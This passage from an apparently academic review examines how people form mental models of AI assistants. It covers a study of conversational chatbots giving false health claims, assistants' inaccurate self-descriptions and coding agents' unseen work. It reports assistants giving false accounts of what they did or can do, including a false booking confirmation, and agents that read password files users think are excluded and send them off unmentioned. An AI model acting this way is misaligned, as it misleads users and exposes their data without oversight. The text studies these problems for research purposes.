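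Their paper proposes a workshop and reports no data on whether people are misled. One of Hoefer's participants greeted TellTime before making a correction, and another pictured "a friendly, helpful little guy in the computer". But people often respond socially to machines they know are machines. To show that conversation does harm, a researcher has to find that it changes what people believe.

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested this with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant wrote in a highly conversational style for some participants but not for others. The researchers also varied the means of checking. Some people had none, some saw a small warning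 icon, some could press a button to see whether evidence supported the reply, and some had to press it before continuing.

People trusted the false information more when the style was conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to apply it. If that explanation is right, a crude belief about machines was partly protecting people from bad medical advice, much as believing in burglars made Wash's computer owners safer. But someone who holds that belief firmly may never ask an assistant for help with a difficult letter to a relative.

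The warning icon did not reduce trust. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news report, trust fell only among people who pressed the button, and nearly half of those with the option to check did so. People who choose to check may already be more suspicious. Those who had no choice provide better evidence on this point because the researchers assigned them to that group.

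The experiment shows that a conversational style makes people more trusting. But because every participant received false information, it can't show whether the style makes people worse at telling good answers from bad. It might also make them more willing to believe a correct answer they would otherwise have dismissed. To find out, researchers would have to give people a mixture of true and false answers in each style. They could also let people ask about their own health problems, since someone who picks a question from a list has little reason to care about the reply.

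### What an assistant says about itself

People can ask an assistant what it can do, as a man in the study by Zhang and colleagues did before giving ChatGPT his medical results. The answer may be misleading. The labels on Norman's refrigerator were misleading too, but they were the same for every owner, and a researcher could copy them down. An assistant's description of itself can change with the wording of the question, and may differ even between two people who use the same wording.

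An assistant's description of itself can also be wrong or unhelpful, as with Gemini's false booking confirmation, the models that overestimated which tasks they could complete, and GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. These cases concern different things (what a system has done, how well it will do and why it gave an answer), so they don't give a single accuracy rate for self-descriptions.

An assistant can also deny having an ability that it has. Most of the text it learned from is older than the current product, so it may describe an older version unless the company's instructions mention the new feature. Users who believe the denial will then expect too little of the assistant.

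Researchers could measure how accurately an assistant describes its abilities by asking it 50 questions about them, each in several wordings, and then testing the answers. They should count false claims and false denials separately. In interviews, they could ask participants how they know that an assistant can or can't do something. If the answer is "it told me", they should ask to see the conversation. The participant may have reasoned well from a false statement, and a lesson about language models that didn't mention self-descriptions would not correct the source of the error.

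### Work that users do not see

A user can read their conversation with an assistant, but an agent may open dozens of files and web pages and mention few of them in its report. Sanchez and colleagues therefore expect people's mental models of agents to be harder to form and to study. They give the example of a programmer who thinks a coding agent can't read the files listed in ".gitignore". The mistake is understandable, because the list does keep files out of a project's shared record.

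Ordinary use is unlikely to correct the mistake. If the agent reads a file of passwords and sends it to the company that runs the model, the code still works just as well. Similarly, the owners of hijacked computers in Wash's study had no symptom to notice, because the harm fell on others. A think-aloud session wouldn't help much either, since the programmer may not mention files he thinks the agent can't reach.

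Agents are easier to study than thermostats in one respect, because many keep a detailed log of the files they open and the commands they run, whereas Kempton had only hourly settings. Researchers could set up a project containing a file of invented passwords, list that file in ".gitignore", and have programmers give an agent a routine job. Before the agent starts, each programmer would mark the files they expect it to open and the information they expect to leave the computer. The researchers would then compare these predictions with the log and discuss the differences with the programmer, as Eslami and colleagues did with hidden posts.

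Researchers would have to run the same job more than once. An agent might leave a file of passwords alone nine times and open it the tenth time because it was looking for the cause of an error. A programmer who had watched only the first nine runs would have good reason to think the file was safe.
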